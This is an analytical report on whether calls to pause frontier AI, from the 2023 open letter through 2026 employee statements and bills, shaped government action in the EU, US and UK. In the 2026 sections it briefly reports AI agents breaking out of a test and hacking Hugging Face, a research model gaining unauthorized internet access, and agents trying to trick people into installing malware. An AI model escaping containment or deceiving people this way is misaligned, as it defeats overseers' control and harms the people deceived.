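The legislators' reply cites the letter, which is good evidence that the letter prompted it. But they also said that the rapid improvement of powerful AI and wide public access to it had made them reconsider their work. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) notes that a separate group of AI experts had just asked the EU to widen the Act.

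The promised rules predated the letter. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had not dealt with general-purpose AI. *General Approach on AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2022) announced new provisions for it on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release, so governments must have been negotiating them before ChatGPT came out. The Council's cautious version would have applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, but only after a consultation, an impact assessment and a further legal act.

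Parliament's negotiators went further on 14 March, eight days before the letter. As Meyer (2023), in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*, described their proposal, a company like OpenAI would have to:

- let outside auditors examine its system's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability
- document the risks it could not reduce
- find and reduce biases in its training data

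A company that substantially modified such a system would take on similar duties. The claim that the letter put general-purpose AI into the Act is therefore unsupported. The proposal also resembles two of the letter's requests, auditing and oversight of powerful systems, so someone comparing only the letter and the final law could easily mistake an existing plan for a response to the letter.

The letter may still have made the rules harder to drop. Within a month, legislators from across Parliament had publicly committed to regulating foundation models. Parliament adopted its position in June, and in October Tudorache told Euronews (2023) that the duties on these models were one of the main points still in dispute. Fortune (2023) reported that in November France, Germany and Italy unexpectedly rejected the rules and proposed that the companies regulate themselves. The final law nevertheless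 kept duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. If Parliament's negotiators held out partly because of their promise in April, the letter had some influence on the outcome. Minutes of the autumn talks could show whether anyone mentioned it. Comparing the draft of 14 March with the text Parliament's committees approved in May would show whether the duties grew in between.

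The Future of Life Institute was also lobbying directly on the AI Act, and members of its staff published a proposed definition of general-purpose AI systems. The institute may have influenced the law through this work even if the letter had no effect.

The European case fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. The alarm of spring 2023 advanced rules that specialists had already drafted, and Parliament declined the new idea of a pause.

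### Senate hearings

Six months after the letter, Tegmark linked it to US Senate hearings when he spoke to Albergotti. The official record of the first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains better evidence about why senators held it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, opened the hearing by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by software that imitated his voice. He said Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and must not repeat the mistake. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Neither man mentioned the letter in his opening statement.

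Hawley raised the letter late in the hearing, when he asked the witnesses whether they supported a six-month halt to "any further AI development". Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying that the letter covered only systems like GPT-5 and supported research on making AI trustworthy. He added that he had endorsed it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to stop the release of systems to perhaps 100 million people without an outside safety review. Altman and IBM's Christina Montgomery did not support a pause, though Altman thought one might become necessary later.

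Other senators dismissed the idea of a pause. Senator Blumenthal said that "the world won't wait," pointing to rivals abroad. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* quotes Senator Cory Booker saying that no organization existed to enforce a pause and that "nobody's pausing."

The letter had reached senators, at least one of whom remembered it as a demand to stop all AI development. There is good evidence that it became part of the discussion, but none that it caused the hearing. The senators gave other reasons, and ChatGPT is enough to explain their interest. The institute did submit a memorandum, one of ten documents that outsiders supplied for the record. Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy supplied three.

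The letter may have had more influence through the people who signed it. Marcus, a signatory, called in his testimony for safety reviews before release, a monitoring agency and money for safety research. Bengio and Russell, who had also signed, testified before the same subcommittee in July. That September Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing system for AI, which Marcus thought was very similar to what he had requested. This influence is plausible, but all three men were prominent enough to be invited without the letter. Altman, who had not signed, asked for a licensing agency at the same hearing as Marcus, so the senators could have got the idea from him.

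### The White House and the executive order

The May meeting with company heads and the July commitments also came after the letter. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* included the commitments among the developments that followed, but gave no evidence that officials were reacting to the letter. The administration was already working on AI before ChatGPT and had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022. The commitments were voluntary, and Aguirre told Axios they were "not nearly up to the task".

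The executive order of 30 October had more force. It directed developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, as Aguirre noted in his retrospective. It also required companies to report large clusters of computing power, which closely matched the letter's request to track them.

A close match between the letter and the order is weak evidence of influence, because the idea was already in circulation. Altman had told senators in May that a licensing system could apply to models above some threshold of computing power, and policy researchers had discussed such thresholds for years. The order does not mention the letter, but that is also weak evidence, since presidents rarely name campaign groups in executive orders. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described the order as dealing with bias, lost jobs and national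 security, in contrast to the British government's interest in doomsday scenarios. This evidence does not support a link between the letter and the order, though a memo showing that officials took the reporting rule from the letter would.

### Bletchley Park and the British safety institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June on a visit to Washington, days after the extinction statement. ITPro Today links the announcement to that statement. Tudorache, however, told the same reporters that "everyone was asleep at the wheel" in Britain before the March letter, and that Sunak began warning about AI in earnest only after it.

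Tudorache is a useful witness because he dealt with governments on AI policy every week. But he was also criticizing an approach that competed with his own law, and although he described when Sunak had changed his tone, he offered no evidence of why. Britain published a light-touch plan for AI regulation a week after the letter, so the letter did not change policy immediately. By the end of May, Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

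Sunak's government had other reasons for the summit and its theme. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said the prime minister focused on existential risk to avoid repeating work in forums such as the G7. Critics saw Sunak as an unpopular leader trying to attract technology companies and regain some of the influence Britain had lost by leaving the EU. The Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, recorded complaints before the event that the guest list was narrow and that hypothetical dangers were getting too much attention.

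European legislators had publicly proposed a summit in April, in their reply to the letter, but they addressed the request to von der Leyen and Biden, and Sunak may never have read it. The letter could plausibly have contributed to the summit, but the extinction statement is a better explanation because of its timing and because Sunak too spoke of humanity losing control of AI.

At the summit, 28 countries signed a declaration promising to cooperate on AI safety. Among the other results, Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* lists:

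- an agreement that governments would test models and that developers would submit them for testing
- a permanent AI Safety Institute in Britain
- an international advisory panel on frontier AI
- a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair

The safety institute is the most substantial of these. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government said it had first announced in a review of defence and foreign policy. *How Refreshing?*, an assessment by the defence think tank RUSI, dates that review to 13 March, nine days before the letter, so the claim that the letter created the taskforce is unsupported.

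The taskforce's purpose shifted between April and June. In April the government emphasized national AI capabilities and uses in public services, with safety as one aim among several. By June the UK government was promising, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, that the taskforce would "lead vital AI safety research". Ian Hogarth, its new chair, had signed the pause letter. The letter plausibly contributed to this shift by making its signatories' concerns respectable. But Hogarth was already a well-known AI investor, and in April he had written a Financial Times essay about a dangerous race to "God-like AI". Ministers could have chosen him for either reason without knowing he had signed the letter.

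### The institute's account and other assessments

The Future of Life Institute organized the letter and was campaigning for further regulation. It had an interest in the letter being seen as a success, which would encourage supporters and make politicians more likely to listen. Its retrospectives nevertheless admit that the main demand was not met. *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* says the race between companies had intensified, and *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) concedes the failure in its title. These admissions are credible because they run against the institute's interest, although an organization that wants new laws also gains from saying the danger is still growing.

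Its claims of influence are less reliable. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) says the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", which the search and news data contradict. It introduces its list of government steps with the words "since then", which are accurate but encourage readers to assume the letter caused those steps. The anniversary pieces present the executive order, Bletchley and the AI Act in the same way, and don't mention that the Act's rules for general-purpose AI were under negotiation before the letter.

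In September 2023, Aguirre told Axios that the British summit was now the best hope for slowing AI development. Axios called this "a subtle reframing" of his original goal, but the institute had hoped for slower measures from the start, so the change was smaller than it looks.

Axios judged that the organizers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term. It credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, and noted that regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules. Its evidence was mostly polls and the order of events. China had been regulating AI-generated content since January 2023, so there is little reason to connect its rules with the letter.

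Marcus gave the letter "some credit" for increased attention to AI policy worldwide, including public hearings, but said American policy was still largely notional. He also slightly regretted signing, because people kept misreading the letter as a call to ban all AI research. His account deserves a little more weight than the institute's because he had signed the letter but not written it, and was willing to list what it had not achieved. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, thought the letter's authors had lost credibility with AI developers and told Axios that the letter "hurts the cause". He had a commercial reason to dislike a pause, and he gave no example of a developer who had become less cautious.

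A more recent paper by Roussel and colleagues cites the letter's more than 30,000 signatures as evidence that concern about uncontrolled AI is rising. Two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, so it isn't an independent assessment. The signatures show that many people were worried in 2023, but not whether governments became more worried after reading the letter.

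### What remained by late 2026

| Step taken in 2023 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| US executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and still testing frontier models |
| AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | In the final law, and in application since August 2025 |
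| AI Act's rules for high-risk uses | Delayed |
| International summits | Continued, under titles that no longer mention safety |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's licensing proposal | Never became law |

The executive order was the easiest step to undo, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order without Congress. Trump did so on his first day in office. The two safety institutes lasted longer, but both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names. The British institute also began to focus more on crime and national security and less on bias. Later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Paris meeting was called the "AI Action Summit" and the New Delhi meeting the "AI Impact Summit".

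The EU's rules for general-purpose models have lasted best, partly because they are in a law that only another law can change. Companies have tried to delay them. In Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), dozens of European start-ups and investors asked for "a well-calibrated pause" in regulation. The duties on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, have been less secure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers push for fixed AI Act deadlines* describes members of Parliament who wanted firm dates so that the Commission could not decide when the duties would begin. The delay is a setback for the AI Act, but the letter could not have brought about these duties, because the Commission had already proposed them in 2021.

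## Calls for a pause in 2025 and 2026 and how governments responded

By early December 2026, no government had imposed a pause on frontier AI development. The US government held back several frontier models that summer, but it began doing so before AI company staff asked for help slowing down, and it was reacting to what the models could do. The calls mostly led to speeches, bills and plans for new committees. The government action they are most likely to have hastened is an executive order in California.

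### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The *Statement on Superintelligence* had a wider range of signatories than the 2023 letter. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. Hardin lists both Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Under Lohmann's model of protest, a politician should learn more from unexpected signatories like these than from another letter by the same computer scientists.

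Governments did little in the next few months that anyone can trace to the statement. The European Commission moved in the opposite direction in November 2025, when it proposed postponing part of the AI Act. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law, in December, but the legislature had passed it in June. The United Nations had created a scientific panel on AI in August, two months before the statement.

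The statement may have done more to build alliances. In September 2026, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders attended the same Washington conference on AI, about a week before Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. But both men had been attacking technology companies for years and could have come together without the statement.

### Restrictions that came before the July statement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) credits this disclosure with prompting the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper.

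In an executive order on 2 June, Trump told agencies to develop a classified test for identifying "covered frontier models", according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group skeptical of AI regulation. Developers could choose to give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier version of the order would have allowed 90 days.

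Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* two days after the order, so the order can't have been a response to it unless officials had seen a draft. Most newspapers quoted the paper's sentence about an "option" to pause, but Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Laboratories in several countries would need ways to check that the others had stopped, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic promised that its institute would work on verification, but it made no specific requests of governments in its closing proposals.

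Over the same two months the administration restricted individual models. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. These restrictions are the closest any government has come to imposing a pause, but they limited who could use finished models and did not stop anyone from training new ones.

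### Employees ask for tools

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

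The wording of the employees' request also suggests that government action influenced the call, not only the reverse. The request, which the blogger thezvi quotes in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, begins, "Building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". The employees presented their idea as the next step in something Washington had already started.

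The more than a thousand names on *Pacing the Frontier* are weaker evidence of alarm inside the companies than their number suggests, because employees who signed were agreeing with their company's leadership, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the language and that he had already discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials. Even so, a copy of the list from the first day shows 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134, so nearly a quarter apparently saw some risk in signing openly.

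At least one member of Congress supported the statement within a week. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a moderate New Jersey Democrat, announced his support on 4 August. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), his office gives two reasons for concern, the warnings from people building AI and the recent hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also calls for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the employees had not requested. This is good evidence that he noticed the statement, but he might have wanted the same rules after the hacking alone.

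On 3 September, the state legislators who sponsored frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outside parties could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were turning to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They described incidents as the "warning shot". They didn't mention the July statement, but they or their staff had probably read it, because they wrote of initiatives "to pace the frontier", a fairly distinctive phrase.

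### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had quit Anthropic. He had been there for four months and gave up his equity. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon called for more coordination in the industry and said that safety decisions should not be left to discussions inside companies.

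Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. The July statement had over a thousand more names and asked for much less, but no comparable rush followed it. The theory of costly signals predicts this difference, since Coxon had made a sacrifice to give his warning and most of the signatories had not.

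Other explanations also fit. Two of Coxon's colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him while keeping their jobs, so legislators were also hearing from current staff. The evaluation group METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack less than two weeks earlier, and elections were eight weeks away. A warning that everyone might die also makes a better headline than a request for governance tools.

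Congress also responded mostly with talk. Solender described federal lawmakers as at the "concepts of a plan" stage. House Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a vote on a narrow bill about data centers but gave no sign of planning broader AI rules. A group of House Democrats asked him to delay the recess, due at the end of the following week, until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026)). On 15 September, St. George reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (2026) that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

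Many Democrats, like Republican leaders, were content to wait. AI Tech Brief reported that many senior Democrats had said privately earlier in the year that they saw no advantage in publishing a frontier AI bill before the next Congress, because they expected to win back the House. After Coxon's post, many Democrats still spoke of AI as something to take up in 2027. His warning seems to have made AI a higher priority without changing the party's timetable.

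### What company heads asked for in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and he wanted governments to make its competitors do the same.
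- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei also said he had rejected a pause in 2023 because he thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two would be very useful. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet.

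Altman and Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Amodei's plan was the most detailed, and he said it did not mean halting training. A legislator who cited "the industry" in support of an immediate pause was therefore going well beyond what its leaders had asked for.

President Trump rejected even the milder request, and on 14 September he called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy". Vice President JD Vance expressed caution, and Johnson largely deferred to the White House. The White House accord followed two weeks later. The September warnings may have contributed to it, but it was voluntary and imposed no rules.

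### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also impose a pause on the most advanced systems below that level until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

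After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before deploying one. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a less noticed provision that would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, this could cover existing models, since the state legislators had complained three weeks earlier about AI agents trying to trick people into installing malicious software.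 How much the bill would initially prohibit depends on definitions that a department not yet created would have to apply.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill by name. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Endorsing the bill was riskier than signing the July statement, because the bill could shut an employer out of its main business.

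The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised Sanders and Casar but declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach". His statement distinguished a moderate group from the bill's sponsors, but it is not evidence of a positive radical flank effect.

The bill had almost no chance of passing in a Republican Congress, and it lapses if it doesn't pass before the session ends in early January 2027. If Democrats then control both chambers, Sanders and Casar could reintroduce it, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

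### Milder bills and new committees

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require developers to build a human-activated "kill switch" into AI systems. After Coxon's post, Moran called for prudent policymaking to reduce the risks, but also said "we need AI to flourish".

A more detailed bill, GAAIA, was pending in June, before the employees' statement. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it would set up a transparency system modeled on state laws and regular audits by outside organizations licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Auditors would judge whether a company was following its own rules and whether its precautions were adequate for catastrophic risks. The draft had no way to force a company to follow their advice.

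In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had written and circulated in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

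A select committee on AI was the idea that gained the most support after Coxon's resignation. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan one, and Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Some members disliked the idea because it might take work away from existing committees, but most of Solender's sources thought it was widely supported and had a decent chance of being created.

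One of its supporters, a senior Democrat on another committee, thought Coxon was wrong. This lawmaker, who spoke anonymously, said Congress needed to understand AI better, and preferred to have a select committee do the work. Rasmusen's model of political action predicted this kind of response. The response also shows how little such support can require of a lawmaker, since part of the appeal was that someone else's staff would have to learn about AI.

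### Calls since the midterms

After the Democrats' victory in November, more members of Congress began to ask for a halt. Sanders declared a national emergency over AI, and a congresswoman called for a superintelligence ban and a pause. In an interview that Popli published on 7 December, Senator Slotkin asked for the first time for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China. Her plan also includes an AI Bill of Rights (McNamara, 2026, *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*).

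Slotkin also wants a committee, but a stronger one than Gallego's, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Congress set up that committee in 1946 with members from both parties and both chambers. It could send bills to both chambers, but only the chambers could pass them. Slotkin (2026) called her proposed committee "the first step" and said it should have full power to pass laws and oversee the industry. She will be in the majority from January, so she is more likely to get the committee than the pause.

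Other members took a middle position. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, are launching a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. A caucus is a group of like-minded members with no formal powers. Whitesides said Washington too often presents a false choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether.

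That remark can support either side of the argument about radical flanks. Whitesides used the idea of a ban to make his own guardrails sound reasonable, as campaigners for a pause hope moderates will. He also distanced himself from the idea, as Leicht predicted moderates would. It is impossible to tell whether the idea of a ban helped him recruit a Republican, because Moran had already put his name to the kill switch bill.

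Amodei responded to the new calls on 6 December. He repeated that the US should pause only if China did. He doubted that China would agree, but said "we should try" (AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026)). Meanwhile, he wanted strong regulation in democracies, tighter chip controls and better security at the laboratories. He hoped these would slow China enough to let democracies slow down too.

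### The UN, China, Britain and the EU

Trump spoke at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day before Sanders unveiled his bill. He repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race the United States was winning. An international pause needs American support, so his speech was a serious setback for anyone seeking one through the UN.

China's president, Xi Jinping, was on a state visit to Washington that week. Sanders urged Trump to agree with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a smaller agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". More than ten weeks later, Amodei still rated the chance of China joining a pause as "very low", which suggests the visit had not produced the kind of agreement his condition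 requires.

In Britain and the EU, the traceable responses came from individual legislators. Eight members attended PauseAI's February conference at the European Parliament. According to da Rui and Fournes, the conference led Brando Benifei to suggest extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI toward conditional restrictions on development above certain capability levels. This is still only a suggestion, but it is a noticeable move toward a pause, which Benifei and other legislators had declined in their reply to the 2023 letter.

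### PauseAI's record

PauseAI reports that a campaign around the AI summit in India sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries, and that its German group briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and got 152 professors to sign a statement in favor of red lines. It also says its London march was far larger than its first protest in May 2023, which only a handful of people attended. This is evidence of growing effort, but it doesn't show that any government acted differently.

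The best example of influence concerns safety testing, and an outside source, TIME, reported part of it. In August 2025 TIME covered an open letter, organized by PauseAI, in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Da Rui and Fournes say the coverage established that Britain's AI Security Institute had no access to the model before its release. Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter.

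Google may have intended to do so anyway, and it had commercial reasons to look cooperative. Still, the order of events is consistent with PauseAI having influenced the company. The demand was specific, and Google did what it had been accused of neglecting. This was PauseAI's most convincing success, and the request was much milder than a pause.

The group had funds only until October 2026. It estimated that it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to expand as planned.

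### What the calls added

Most of the official steps of 2026 have an obvious cause other than a call for a pause.

| Date | Step | Government action? | Likeliest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump's order on voluntary model reviews | Yes | Mythos's hacking ability |
| June–July | Restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | Yes | The models' capabilities |
| Early September | Senator Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | No | Hugging Face attack |
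| 18 September | Governor Newsom's order in California | Yes | Unclear; followed Coxon's post and Amodei's essay |
| 23 September | Sanders–Casar bill | No | Sanders's existing campaign, Coxon's post |
| 29 September | White House accord with companies | No | Unclear; incidents and industry warnings |
| December | House AI safety caucus | No | Midterms, wider concern about AI |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order speeding up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, ten days after Coxon's post and six days after Amodei's essay. Newsom is a possible presidential candidate, and the Associated Press described a rush of proposals from such candidates. The warnings plausibly affected the order's timing, but the law already existed, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. Emails among the governor's staff from early September could show what prompted the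 order.

The companies' own pauses followed incidents too. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

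These were real halts to frontier development, which nobody achieved in 2023. OpenAI said it halted work in September because the research model had internet access. It had already pledged in its safety policy to pause if a model reached the "critical" level of risk. Several outside experts told Fortune that the July incident may have crossed that threshold. Two months of public talk about pacing could have made stopping easier to explain to staff and investors, but there is no direct evidence of this.

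The calls' clearest contribution was to give legislators an argument. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio complained that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated" while Johnson did nothing. Sanders said that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue. Neither could have argued this from the Hugging Face attack alone, because the argument depends on what insiders said about it. The incidents gave politicians a reason to worry, and the insiders' calls made that worry harder to dismiss as ignorance of the technology.

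### The backlash

The anonymous lawmaker who favored a select committee also said that making extreme predictions like Coxon's "usually undermines their credibility". The Internet Governance Project made a similar complaint about the whole movement, pointing out that humans were still around three years after the 2023 letter. This is a weak refutation, because the letter had not predicted extinction by 2026. Coxon's warning will be easier for legislators to check, because he gave the end of the decade as a date. The harm seems modest so far, since even this skeptical lawmaker wanted Congress to study AI.

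A more damaging charge is that companies call for restraint to protect themselves. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before its June paper. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), said that to show it is sincere, the laboratory with the best model should promise not to use it for frontier research but let everyone else do so. He said Anthropic was doing the opposite.

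Amodei replies that his company has long supported regulation despite such accusations and accepted outside evaluators before anyone required it to. This does burden the company, though much less than Howard's proposal would. The planned share sale is ambiguous evidence, because describing a product as dangerously powerful may impress investors, but a real pause would hurt a company that needs rapid growth to justify its share price. Anthropic's weak draft bill is better evidence for the critics, because it shows what the company asked for when it expected only legislators to read the draft.

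Opponents in Washington most often mention China. Skeptics of an international pause add that every major power would have a strong incentive to cheat and nobody could force a large country to comply. Anthropic accepts much of this but points to the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can verify restraint, while admitting that such verification systems took decades to build. The Internet Governance Project answers that persuading rival states to commit is harder than knowing how to verify a pause, which was never the main obstacle.

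The objection that China would keep going if America slowed down is stronger against some demands than others. Gottheimer has said that America must "keep building the infrastructure that allows us to lead", which put him at odds with colleagues who wanted to freeze data center construction, but he supported the employees' request for tools. Slotkin tried to answer the objection by including a halt to chip sales in her plan, so that China would have to slow down too.

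The industry's political spending is harder to counter with arguments. Casar warned fellow Democrats not to "let the AI money silence us", apparently referring to the industry's super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, doubted that Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it". This spending began before the 2026 calls for a pause. The best-known group, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, for sponsoring the RAISE Act. Moderates fear that calling for a pause would provoke industry opposition, but supporters of much milder rules had already attracted it. After the midterms, Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well.

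### Why data center moratoria succeed

Local campaigns against data centers have won binding decisions, while national campaigns for an AI pause have won none. The local campaigns won in the November ballots, and House leaders responded to them while ignoring AI safety. In September, Johnson scheduled a bill meant to protect residents from the costs of data centers. Members of Congress have also taken up the campaigns' demand, including Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, who in October asked for a pause on new data centers (Deto (2026), in *Summer Lee wants a pause on new data centers*).

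This is partly because a town can usually grant what the campaigners want. It can refuse a permit under existing planning law, without a new department or a treaty. The drawbacks of a data center also fall on people who live nearby and can vote on it, while much of the benefit goes elsewhere. The argument about competition with China carries little weight in a single county, since the company can build in the next one.

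That last advantage also limits how much the moratoria can affect AI. A refused permit may raise costs and cause delays, but frontier training continues as long as another place accepts the data center. Local bans would slow training only if they became common enough to make sites or electricity scarce. The China argument would then apply to them too, and opponents would have a stronger reason to ask Congress or the White House to override them.

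## Government money for safety research

Public funding for AI safety research has grown since March 2023, most visibly in Britain, but the ministers who announced the money gave reasons other than calls for a pause. The funding most likely to have been influenced by the 2023 letter is the £100 million that Britain committed to its Foundation Model Taskforce 33 days later. But the government had announced the taskforce before the letter, and at first it wanted the money mostly for building and using AI.

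Government spending on AI safety research is easy to overcount. Governments often announce the same sum twice, and they use "AI safety" to cover testing products, writing standards and protecting computer networks as well as research.

### A research program that predates the letter

In February 2023, a few weeks before the letter, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It planned to spend $20 million over 2023 and 2024, with $15 million from public money and $5 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

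The NSF program funded research grants, so it is one of the closest matches to the letter's request for public funding of technical safety research. Grant topics included detecting when an AI system meets conditions it was not trained for and working out the internal logic of trained models. The letter can't have caused the program, but the NSF made the first awards months after the letter, so dating the funding by the awards would make it look like a response.

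### Did the letter raise £100 million?

The argument that the letter influenced funding for the British taskforce begins with timing. On 24 April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave the taskforce £100 million in start-up funding. IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* mentioned the proposed pause but did not say it had led to the funding. The forum post *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest* quotes a call for staff by Ian Hogarth, who signed the letter and became the taskforce's chair in June: "We have £100m to spend on AI safety".

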